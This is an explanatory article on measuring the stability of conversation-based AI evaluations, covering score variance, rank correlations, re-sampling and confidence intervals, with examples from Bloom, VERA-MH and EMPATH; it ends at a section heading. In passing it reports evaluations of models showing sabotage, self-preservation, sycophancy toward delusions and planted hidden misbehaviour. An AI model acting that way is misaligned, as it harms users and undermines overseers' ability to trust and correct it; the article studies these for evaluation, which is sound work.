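# Measuring the stability of conversation-based AI evaluations: rating variance within models and rank consistency between them

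## What does it mean for a conversation-based evaluation to be stable?

In a conversation-based evaluation, an AI model holds several conversations, a judge rates each one, and the average rating becomes the model's score. Developers and outside researchers use these evaluations to test for behaviour that a single question and answer may not reveal, such as whether a chatbot notices a passing suicidal remark after many turns or goes along with a user's delusions. Each run covers only a small sample of the conversations the model could have had. The evaluation is stable to the extent that another sample would have given the same result, which can mean either the same score for each model or the same ranking of the models.

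### From persona to ranking

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for chatbots that people turn to for mental-health support, has all the usual parts. It starts from 100 personas, written descriptions of fictional people that cover their age, their money worries, how isolated they are and how readily they disclose suicidal thoughts. Thirty personas are at high risk of suicide, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at no risk. A language model, the simulated user, plays one persona in a chat with the model under test for at most 30 turns. Another language model, the judge, then answers up to 35 questions about the finished conversation, most of them yes-or-no. Its answers lead to a rating on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help.

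For each dimension, VERA-MH reports the share of relevant conversations that received each rating. This share is a mean in which each conversation counts as 1 if it received the rating and 0 if it did not. The terms "rating" and "score" therefore apply both to evaluations that report percentages and to those that average points on a scale. Sorting the models by score gives the ranking.

If the same team runs the test again the next day with the same personas, prompts and models, the numbers will probably differ, because a language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. The simulated user may open with a different sentence, the model under test responds to that sentence, and after ten turns the new conversation can have little in common with the old one. The judge, also a language model, adds some variation of its own. NAAIMES's *Automated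 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI measurement, warns that outputs still vary when the "temperature" (the setting that controls randomness in word choice) is zero, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests.

Verdicts on a single test case can vary widely between runs. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports ten runs of an unchanged set-up on each of four test cases. A case counted as stable if at least eight of its ten runs ended in the same verdict, and three of the four cases did not meet that threshold. As the paper acknowledges, ten runs can reveal only gross instability, but an evaluator who had run each case once would have seen no instability at all.

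### Bloom and its error bars

An average rating over many conversations varies less than a single rating. To find out how much less, an evaluator has to repeat the evaluation and compare the averages. One example uses Bloom, an open-source tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them with the model under test, and has a judge rate each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) reported results for 16 models on four behaviours. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for every pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Their headline score is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

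Of the tests for the four behaviours, only the one for delusional sycophancy (the tendency to validate a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs) closely fits the definition of a conversation-based evaluation. Bloom runs it as five-turn chats with a simulated user. The test for self-preferential bias (a model favouring itself when it should judge neutrally) is a single exchange, and the tests for sabotage and self-preservation put the model in a simulated environment with no user present.

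Three suites give three scores per model, and the error bars in Bloom's charts show the standard deviation of those scores. If a model scored 40, 43 and 46 per cent, its mean would be 43 and the distances from the mean would be −3, 0 and 3. The variance is the sum of the squared distances divided by one less than the number of scores, which here is 18/2 = 9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 3 percentage points, and is in the same units as the score. A long error bar means the model's score varied a lot between suites.

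Three scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, though. If the scores follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true one from about 1.6 to about 19. A short bar for one model is therefore weak evidence that its score would repeat. The pattern over all 64 pairings of model and behaviour is stronger evidence, and Gupta and colleagues describe the bars as mostly small. Some bars would be small in any case, because a model that almost never shows a behaviour will score close to zero in every suite.

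### Whether the result repeats, and whether it is right

Stability can mean that a model's score would repeat if the evaluation were run again, or that the order of the models would stay the same. Whether the scores are right is a question of validity.

Stability has two measures, one for scores and one for rankings. Average within-model variance is the variance of each model's score across different samples of conversations, averaged over all models. A low value means that scores change little from sample to sample. Rank consistency is the average Spearman's ρ between the model rankings that different samples produce. Spearman's ρ is a correlation between two rankings that ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

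Bloom's sycophancy results illustrate why score variance and rank consistency must be measured separately. In the chart that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.00, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score close to that, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores 0.02, or two conversations in a hundred. All four scores could repeat almost perfectly while the order of the four models changed with every suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.88, would stay far behind them even if its score moved by 0.10.

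Which measure matters depends on the decision. Scores need to be repeatable if they will be compared with a pass mark, or if a developer will compare a new version of a chatbot with the published score of the old one. Spring Health, a mental-health company that co-led the development of VERA-MH, announced that its own system had scored 82 out of 100. Nobody can tell from that score alone whether the system would reach a pass mark of 80 in another run, because that depends on how much the score varies between runs. A hospital choosing one of five chatbots needs only a consistent ranking. If an unusually strict judge takes five points off every model, the scores can't be reliably compared with a fixed pass mark, but the hospital's choice stays the same.

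Bloom offers a partial example of scores changing while the ranking holds. For self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues varied the number of example transcripts, the length of the conversation and the amount of reasoning that the evaluating model could do. The absolute rates changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased of four Claude models in nearly every configuration. Anthropic called the rankings largely consistent, which is fair for Sonnet 4.5's position but overstates the consistency of the other three. On Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.66 across numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning. These experiments deliberately changed the settings, so they are a harsher test than repeating an unchanged evaluation.

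Showing that an evaluation is valid takes different evidence from showing that it is stable. NAAIMES distinguishes construct validity (whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world). It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists validity and reproducibility as separate requirements for evaluations. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, also treats the two separately.

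A result can be very stable and still be wrong. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had language models play patients and scored them on a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. The scores barely changed from one conversation to the next, but they were systematically higher than the published true values, with the largest gap for milder cases. An evaluation that used these patients as simulated users would test every chatbot, in every run, with users whose symptoms are too severe, and repeating the runs would not reveal the error.

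Evidence that an evaluation is valid has to come from something other than repeated runs. Gupta and colleagues rated 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ratings with those of Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in their benchmarks; the correlation was 0.86. They also gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom separated the altered model from the normal one in nine. The 0.86 is a Spearman correlation, the statistic used for rank consistency, but here it compares two sets of ratings for the same transcripts and doesn't show whether the models would rank in the same order again. Stability still limits validity, because a score that moves by ten points from run to run cannot be right each time.

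### Re-sampling and re-running

"We repeated the evaluation" can describe quite different procedures. In re-sampling, the evaluator repeatedly draws a random subset of the existing conversations and computes every model's score from it. The models generate no new text, so even a thousand repeats take very little compute. In re-running, the models hold new conversations. VERA-MH generates new conversations in each run, but its judging step can also run separately on stored ones, so evaluators can test the judge by itself.

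| What the evaluator does | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Judges stored conversations again | The conversations | The ratings |
| Re-runs with the same personas or tasks | The personas or tasks | The conversations and their ratings |
| Re-runs with new scenarios, as Bloom does | The description of the behaviour and the settings | The scenarios, the conversations and their ratings |
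| Re-samples stored conversations | The pool of conversations and ratings | Which of them count towards the score |

In Bloom, a "seed" is the configuration file that users start a run from, not a number that makes random choices repeatable, as it is in most software. Two runs from the same seed can produce different scenarios, so the error bars include chance variation in the scenarios as well as in how each conversation went.

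Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two kinds of luck prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise is the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. Wang studied tests with correct answers, but the distinction also applies here if "question" is read as "persona" or "scenario". Rerunning the same personas reveals only prediction noise, while drawing different personas adds data noise. Re-sampling a pool with one conversation per persona captures both, because chance also affected how each stored conversation went. Re-sampling cannot detect anything that the whole pool shares, such as a judge that was lenient throughout. It also makes the evaluation look more stable than it is when each subset includes nearly the whole pool, since the subsets are then almost identical.

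Published reports often omit the procedure used to calculate their error bars. Wang argues that a noise figure can't be interpreted without this information, and criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, similarly argues that evaluators tend to conflate accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions with accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two require different calculations, and a significant difference between models on the fixed set may not be significant for the wider population.

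*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a persona stays in character when its conversation partner presses it to act otherwise. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, each ran three times on the same 565 chat tasks with identical settings. Sol passed 71.9 per cent of the tasks on average and Luna 60.1 per cent, with standard deviations over the three runs of 0.7 and 0.4 percentage points. Results on individual tasks were much less consistent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for Sol and 0.47 for Luna. Many tasks changed from pass to fail or back between runs, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

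When Huang and colleagues re-sampled the tasks, the gap between the models was much less certain than the point or so that those standard deviations suggest. On the tasks with a result in every run for both models, they estimated Sol's lead at 8.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 15.0. Sol is ahead by either measure, which is enough for a buyer who only wants the better model. A buyer deciding whether Sol's advantage is worth a higher price has to work with a range of about 3 to 15 points.

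## How is within-model variance computed, and what does it show?

To compute average within-model variance, an evaluator draws several subsets of the available conversations and scores every model on each one, then takes the variance of each model's scores and averages these variances over the models. If all the models talked to the same personas, it makes sense to draw subsets of personas and use each model's conversations with them, so that no model gets an easier subset than the others.

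Call the number of subsets K and the number of conversations in each subset n. If x stands for one of a model's K scores and x̄ for their mean, the variance calculation from the Bloom example can be written as

s² = Σ(x − x̄)² / (K − 1)

where the sum runs over the K scores. The divisor is K − 1 because the mean comes from the same scores and so lies closer to them than the model's true mean does. Dividing by K would make the result too low on average, by a third when K is 3.

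Suppose four models have these mean ratings, on a ten-point scale, on three subsets:

| Model | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| C | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Model B's scores differ from their mean by 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.08, and dividing by 2 gives a variance of 0.04. The four models' variances add up to 0.15, so the average within-model variance is 0.0375. Its square root, 0.19 points, is roughly how far a score typically falls from its model's mean. B and C also swap ranks between subsets 1 and 2, which only a measure of rank would show.

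Averaging the variance over models makes the estimate more precise. If the four models have the same true variance and their scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their common standard deviation is 0.13 to 0.37 points. For a single model with the same observed spread, the interval would be 0.10 to 1.2 points.

Some researchers average standard deviations instead of variances. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), evaluator models rated the same stories several times. The paper calculates the standard deviation of each story's ratings, averages these across stories, and reports the result alongside an average Spearman correlation. In the table above, the average standard deviation is 0.175, slightly below the 0.19 calculated from the variances, because squaring gives more weight to model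 D's larger variation.

### From one conversation to a subset

The variances in the table are subset-level: they describe how much a mean of n ratings moves. Conversation-level variance describes how much the ratings of single conversations differ, and it is far larger. Write it as σ². If the conversations are independent of one another, the variance of the sum of n ratings is nσ². A score is that sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so

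subset-level variance = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

If a model's ratings have a variance of 4 on a ten-point scale, its subset-level variance is 4/100 = 0.04 when n is 100. The standard deviation is 2 points for single ratings and 0.2 for subset scores. Halving the latter to 0.1 would take 400 conversations per subset. Unless a report states the level, "the variance" could refer to either 4 or 0.04.

An evaluator who has kept the individual ratings can therefore estimate subset-level variance without drawing any subsets, by dividing the variance of the ratings, S², by n. This is much more precise than using a few subset scores. For bell-shaped ratings, a variance estimated from 300 conversations has a typical error of about 8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for one estimated from three subset scores. Similarly, Wang says that when a fixed test is run repeatedly, the standard deviation of a few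 run averages can be quite inaccurate, and that using results on individual questions improves the estimate.

The shortcut depends on the conversations being independent. If a provider updates the judge model between two runs, all the ratings in the second run may shift together, and S²/n won't reflect the shift. Re-running the evaluation can reveal this kind of problem. If scores vary much more between runs than S²/n predicts, something has probably affected whole runs at once.

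### Overlapping subsets

Re-sampling stored conversations raises a different problem. Suppose an evaluator has 200 conversations per model and draws 100 of them for each subset, without taking any conversation twice. Two such subsets share about 50 conversations on average, so their scores resemble each other more than scores from separate sets of 100 would. For a pool of N conversations, the variance of the subset scores around the pool's mean is

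(1 − n/N) × S² / n

With a rating variance of 4, the result is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, half the 0.04 that fresh sets of conversations would give. With subsets of 180, the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and with subsets of 200 it is zero.

The UBC lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* derives the factor. Taking a high rating out of the pool slightly lowers the average of those left, so any two draws in a subset have a small negative covariance, −σ²/(N − 1), where σ² is the variance of the pool with divisor N. Adding the variances and covariances of the n draws and dividing by n² gives (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1). This equals the formula above, which uses S², with divisor N − 1, instead of σ².

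Real evaluations follow the formula closely. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a random part of a benchmark predicts models' scores on the whole. Over 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.17 percentage points with a tenth of the questions and 1.05 with half of them. The corrected formula predicts that the error will fall by two thirds, to 1.06, whereas dividing by the square root of n alone predicts 1.42.

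The correction also matters when an evaluator compares two ways of sampling. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used pilot data to predict how much the standard deviation of a maths score would grow if 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. It grew 3.52-fold. The formula with finite-pool terms predicted 3.49-fold growth, and the textbook version without them predicted 2.77-fold. The textbook prediction was too low because the 100-template design used much of the available pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at one difficulty level, which reduced that design's variance.

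The smaller variance correctly describes how far a subset's score may differ from the score on these 200 conversations, but it understates the variance to expect with new conversations. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own re-sampling, which drew up to 70 of the same 99 coding problems. For an average score, the factor at 70 problems is only 0.29.

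The simplest remedy is to divide the observed variance by (1 − n/N), which turns 0.02 back into 0.04. Another is to split the pool into subsets that share no conversations, though 200 conversations yield only two subsets of 100. An evaluator who publishes the score over all 200 conversations can use the uncorrected 0.02, because it equals the variance of that score (4/200). The two variances are equal only when each subset is exactly half the pool.

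A third remedy is the bootstrap, which draws conversations with replacement, so some may be counted more than once and others not at all. This removes the finite-pool factor. In a July 2026 post, engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommend drawing as many inputs as the pool holds, keeping all runs of each chosen input together, and recomputing the score, then repeating the process many times. The middle 95 per cent of the recomputed scores form a confidence interval. More repetitions make the interval less noisy but add no information about conversations outside the pool.

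### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error of the score is the square root of subset-level variance, and evaluators usually estimate it as √(S²/n). A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If model B's score of 7.2 came from 100 conversations with a rating variance of 4, the standard error would be 0.2 and the interval would run from 6.8 to 7.6. Over many repetitions of the evaluation, about 95 per cent of such intervals should contain the model's true mean.

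Statisticians have long used these formulas, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for using them routinely in tests of language models. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, had already popularised confidence intervals for its rankings, and Meta's technical report on Llama 3 included simple ones, but most question-and-answer tests still reported only a score. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population, so the score estimates a model's underlying skill. Anthropic, where Miller works, calls this population a "question universe" in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024). Miller advises evaluators to print the standard error in brackets under each score, along with the number of questions.

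Conversations that share a persona need a different formula. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between results from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu found a similar effect on the maths test, where the standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. Ten conversations with each of ten personas may therefore estimate a model's score much less precisely than 100 conversations with different personas.

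Repeated runs can mislead in the same way. Zhou and colleagues ran 99 coding problems five times each. Treating the 495 results as independent gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set of 99.

Even with independent conversations, the usual interval can be too narrow in small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. The failure is most obvious when the observed rate is 0 or 100 per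 cent. If a judge finds a dangerous reply in none of 100 conversations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the true rate is exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, which in this example runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent.

The bootstrap did better in a simulation by Indeed: with 100 inputs and one run of each, its intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2 per cent of the time. But the simulated system had an accuracy of 70 per cent, whereas Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies from the whole range between 0 and 100 per cent. Both findings can be right if the bootstrap is unreliable mostly when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent. For a plain average in the middle of the scale, the choice between the bootstrap and the standard formula hardly matters. Miller considers the bootstrap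 unnecessary there, and Indeed found that the two methods gave intervals of almost the same width. The bootstrap is more useful for medians and other statistics whose intervals have no simple formula.

### Units and the ends of the scale

Variance is in squared units, so its size depends on the rating scale. Multiplying the ratings in the four-model table by ten, to put them on a hundred-point scale, would raise the average within-model variance a hundredfold, from 0.0375 to 3.75, without making any model less stable. The standard deviation would rise tenfold, as the scores do, from 0.19 to 1.9 points.

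Converting ratings to a percentage can make the standard error larger relative to the scale. Suppose half of a model's conversations are rated 6 and the other half 7. The ratings have a variance of 0.25, so over 100 conversations the standard error of the mean is 0.05 points, which is negligible on a scale from 1 to 10. If the evaluation instead reports the share of conversations rated 7 or higher, as Bloom does, each conversation counts as 0 or 1. The variance and standard error are numerically the same, but a standard error of 0.05 is now five percentage points.

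Variance also shrinks as the mean approaches either end of a scale. If a share p of conversations scores 1 and the rest score 0, the conversation-level variance is p(1 − p). The standard error over 100 conversations is therefore 5 percentage points when p is 50 per cent and 1.4 points when p is 2 per cent. For ratings from 1 to 10 with mean m, the variance can be at most (m − 1)(10 − m), which is 20.25 for a mean of 5.5 and 4.25 for a mean of 9.5.

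Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times in Bloom and found that ratings varied little for scenarios that almost always or almost never provoked the behaviour. Ratings varied most for scenarios with mid-range averages, where small differences in a conversation could change the result. An evaluation can therefore have low within-model variance just because it is so easy that every model scores near the top, which would also make it much less useful for distinguishing between models.

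### What the average hides

In the four-model table, model D accounts for 60 per cent of the total variance. Without it, the average would fall from 0.0375 to 0.02. An average of 0.0375 could also come from three models whose ratings never changed and a fourth with a variance of 0.15. Evaluators should publish each model's variance beside the average, broken down by metric if the evaluation has several.

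*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) is a safety test for emotional-support chatbots in which a simulated user seeks help and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 10. It has 19 metrics, such as whether the chatbot detects a crisis. Chacón Sartori ran the whole test five times with the same personas and instructions, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's five ratings on each metric. The median standard deviation across the metrics was 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each run used one conversation per metric, so these figures measure variation between individual conversations.

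Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest median standard deviation of the three models, yet its rating for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The median does not reflect how extreme that value is, but a mean variance would. This metric alone, with a variance of 9, adds 9/19 = 0.47 to the average over the 19 metrics, more than twice the square of the median standard deviation. However, the higher average alone would not show that the problem was in the crisis metric.

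Some apparent weaknesses disappeared when Chacón Sartori repeated the test. In the original run, GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6 for referring users to professionals. Over the five re-runs, those ratings averaged 9.4 and 9.3. Other weaknesses persisted, with GPT-5.5 averaging 5.2 on whether its empathy was genuine or manipulative and Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 6.5 on clinical appropriateness.

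DeepSeek V4 Pro's most worrying result came from a scenario in which an older person mentions childhood beatings and then changes the subject to the cost of medication. The chatbot should not bring the abuse up again uninvited. The model failed only some of the time. Over ten re-runs its rating ranged from 3 to 9, and in three of them it was 5 or lower. Chacón Sartori argues that such a spread is a safety property of the model and that evaluators should report it rather than average it away. The distinction between the two levels of variance supports this view, because averaging over more conversations would make the model's score as steady as an evaluator wanted but would not change how often users get the harmful reply.

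The differences between the models' medians are less certain. Chacón Sartori describes standard deviations from five runs as coarse. The judge's ratings in the original run also clustered between 8 and 10, with a mean of 8.49, so the scale's upper limit may have reduced the variation. A range from 2 to 10 on a crisis metric is harder to dismiss, because more runs could only widen it or leave it unchanged.

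## How is rank consistency computed, and what does it miss?

An evaluator computes rank consistency by averaging Spearman's ρ over every pair of conversation subsets. For m models with no tied scores,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two rankings and the sum runs over the models. If the rankings are identical, Σd² is 0 and ρ is 1. The other terms scale the sum so that a complete reversal gives −1.

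In the four-model table from the previous section, the order is A, B, C, D on subset 1 and A, C, B, D on subset 2. B and C each move by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

On subset 3, B and C tie at 7.2. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy, so both get 2.5, and ρ is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 on subset 1 and 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 on subset 3. The products of their deviations from the mean rank add up to 4.5, and the squared deviations add up to 5 and 4.5, so ρ = 4.5/√(5 × 4.5) = 0.95. Subsets 2 and 3 also give 0.95, and the average over the three pairs of subsets is 0.90.

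The short formula is almost exact when there is a single tie, but it can be far off when many models tie, as they may in a safety test that most models pass. Suppose five models are tested on two subsets, and only model P fails on the first and only model Q fails on the second. The short formula gives 0.38, which suggests some agreement, but the correct value is −0.25. If all the models tie on a subset, ρ is undefined. Breaking ties alphabetically doesn't help, because it puts tied models in the same order every time and so creates agreement that isn't in the scores.

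The Pearson correlation between the scores themselves would be 0.96 for subsets 1 and 2, mostly because D scores so far below the others. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), a paper on estimating benchmark scores efficiently, prefers ranks because the size of a model's score affects how much that model influences a Pearson correlation.

Many stability studies report Kendall's τ instead of ρ. τ is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Subsets 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ is easier to interpret than ρ because, if there are no ties, the share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2, which is one in six here.

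τ is usually the lower of the two, so a τ of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.7 don't mean the same amount of agreement. They also respond differently to large moves, because ρ squares the rank differences. With six models, three separate swaps of neighbours give a τ of 0.60 and a ρ of 0.83. If one model falls three places instead, τ is still 0.60 but ρ is 0.66.

### Comparing subsets with each other or with the full set

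K subsets form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five subsets give ten correlations and a hundred give 4,950. These correlations are not independent, because each subset appears in many pairs. The ten correlations from five subsets, for instance, come from only five rankings. Kendall's W, the measure that Bloom's developers used, contains the same information as the average ρ, which equals (KW − 1)/(K − 1) when there are no ties. W can make agreement seem stronger than it is. With three rankings, a W of 0.38 corresponds to an average ρ of only 0.07.

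Some evaluators instead correlate each subset's ranking with the ranking from the full set of conversations. If the three subsets in the example make up the full set, the overall scores are 8.0 for A, 7.2 for both B and C, and 5.3 for D. Subsets 1 and 2 each correlate with that ranking at 0.95 and subset 3 at 1. The average is 0.97, whereas correlating the subsets with each other gives an average of 0.90 on the same data.

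The difference arises partly because the ranking from the full set contains less noise. Suppose a subset has a 90 per cent chance of putting two given models in their true order. Two separate subsets agree only if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On τ's scale, the expected agreement is 0.80 between a subset and the true order, and 0.64 (0.80²) between two subsets.

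*STRABLE* (2026), which ranks machine-learning methods for data tables that contain text, proves this relationship and estimates its size. A ranking from 108 datasets has an expected τ of about 0.93 with the ranking that unlimited datasets would produce (about 3.5 per cent of pairs in a different order), but about 0.90 with the ranking from another 108 datasets (about 5 per cent).

The other cause is that the subset is part of the full set, so a conversation that happens to go well for a model raises its score on both. If the subset contains n of the N conversations, the two scores have a covariance of σ²/N and standard deviations of σ/√n and σ/√N, so their chance errors correlate at √(n/N). For a subset of half the pool, that is 0.71. The two rankings would therefore tend to agree even if all the models were equally good. Two random subsets drawn from the same pool also overlap, but their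 errors correlate only at n/N, or 0.5 when each is half the pool. The correlation is zero if the subsets share no conversations.

Overlap between the test sets matters less when the models' scores are far apart. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether each of 21 small decision models gives consistent probabilities, for instance whether its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. The ranking from 1,200 tests had a ρ of 0.983 with the ranking from the full 12,000. The full suite includes the 1,200, and if they were a random tenth of it, the chance errors in the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.32. But the models' scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9, so chance errors were unlikely to reorder most of them, and the overlap probably explains little of the agreement.

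*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and knowledge, and found very different values with the two methods of comparison. For randomly selected questions, it reports an average τ of 0.91 with the full benchmark but only 0.59 between pairs of bootstrap samples. The choice of comparison cannot explain the whole gap, because if the full benchmark's order is treated as the truth, the squaring argument implies a τ of at least 0.91² = 0.83 between independent samples of the same kind. The two figures probably come from samples of different sizes, or from scores that were combined differently.

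A correlation with the full set is also hard to judge without a reference value, since any large subset will correlate highly with it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removes from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the questions that models could answer from superficial cues, which leaves 476 of 790 question pairs. The rankings of 14 models before and after the removal had a ρ of 0.915. For reference, fifty random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8 per cent of them fell below 0.915, so removing these questions changed the ranking more than most random removals did.

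*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) treats the τ between a subset and the full set as a ceiling, and the τ between two subsets as a measure of repeatability. An evaluator who wants to know whether other conversations would have produced the same ranking needs to compare two subsets, preferably with no conversations in common. Splitting the pool in half makes the evaluation look less stable than it is, because each ranking uses only half the conversations. In *STRABLE*, for example, the expected τ is 0.86 between two sets of 54 datasets and 0.90 between two sets of 108.

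### The effect of the number of models

When two neighbours in a ranking swap places, Σd² is 2 regardless of the number of models, m, and ρ falls by 12/(m(m² − 1)). This drop shrinks quickly as m grows.

| Models | Fall in ρ from one swap of neighbours | ρ if 1st and 2nd swap, 3rd and 4th swap, and so on | Chance that two random rankings are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 1 in 24 |
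| 8 | 0.024 | 0.90 | 1 in 40,320 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 1 in 21 trillion |

With sixteen models, ρ can be 0.98 even if every model changes rank. With four, swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.80, but high values are also more likely to occur by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four have a ρ of at least 0.80 with any given ranking, so two random rankings will reach that level one time in six, compared with about one in 10,000 for sixteen models. The 0.80 between subsets 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence that the order of the four models is more than luck.

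ρ depends on which models are included as well as how many. Adding a fifth chatbot that always comes last would raise the ρ between subsets 1 and 2 from 0.80 to 0.90, although B and C would still swap. Adding several chatbots about as good as B and C could lower it, because their ranks would keep changing between subsets. Values of ρ from different evaluations are therefore not directly comparable. To compare the rank consistency of two evaluations, researchers should run the same models through both. They should also report the number of models with every ρ they publish.

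### Near-ties and first place

ρ depends only on the order of the models. Model D could gain 1.3 points on every subset without changing any of the correlations, because it would still come last each time. A swap between two neighbouring models lowers ρ by the same amount whether their scores are nearly equal or very different.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies, shows how rank comparisons can mislead. Its ranking of 12 models correlated with their ranking on real company changes at ρ = 0.92. The model listed as Sonnet fell from second place to fifth, but the models in fourth to eighth place on real changes scored between −1.18 and −0.98, so a small difference in score could have moved any of them several places. The correlation also depended on two changes at US banks, without which it dropped to 0.73.

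One remedy is to publish a range of ranks for each model, based on the confidence intervals of the scores. In Feng's results, the top model's range is 1 to 2, while the tenth-place model's range is 7 to 15. The ρ of 0.983 does not show this difference.

First place can also change often even when ρ is high. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found this when ranking prompts rather than models. Developers often test several wordings of an instruction and keep the one that scores best, and the paper examines whether the same wording would score best again.

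Du and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K (maths word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They ran the prompts on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. For each subset size of 50, 100 or 200 questions, they used five random seeds to draw different subsets, and they tested all 20 prompts on each subset. The models always chose the most probable next word or word fragment, so differences between the prompt rankings came from the questions drawn, not from randomness in the answers. The five seeds gave ten pairs of rankings for each of the 18 combinations of model, test and subset size.

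The average ρ ranged from 0.28, for Mistral on 50 MMLU questions, to 0.91, for Phi on 200 GSM8K questions. Even at 0.91, only two of the ten pairs of seeds had the same top-ranked prompt, and three different prompts ranked first across the five seeds. Across all 18 combinations, two seeds had the same top-ranked prompt 19 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 5 per cent expected from choosing at random among 20 prompts.

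More questions generally raised ρ but did not reliably produce agreement on the winner. When the subsets for Mistral on GSM8K grew from 100 to 200 questions, ρ rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but the number of pairs that agreed on the winner fell from six out of ten to two. With only ten overlapping pairs, that fall could easily be chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, since agreement on the winner exceeded 30 per cent in only one of the 18 combinations.

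Du and colleagues attribute the instability to prompts with similar average accuracy. Weak prompts ranked low every time, which kept ρ high, while the order of the strong prompts kept changing. The same could happen with chatbots, although a typical comparison includes fewer than 20, and they may differ from one another more than 20 wordings of one instruction do.

### Measures for choosing a winner

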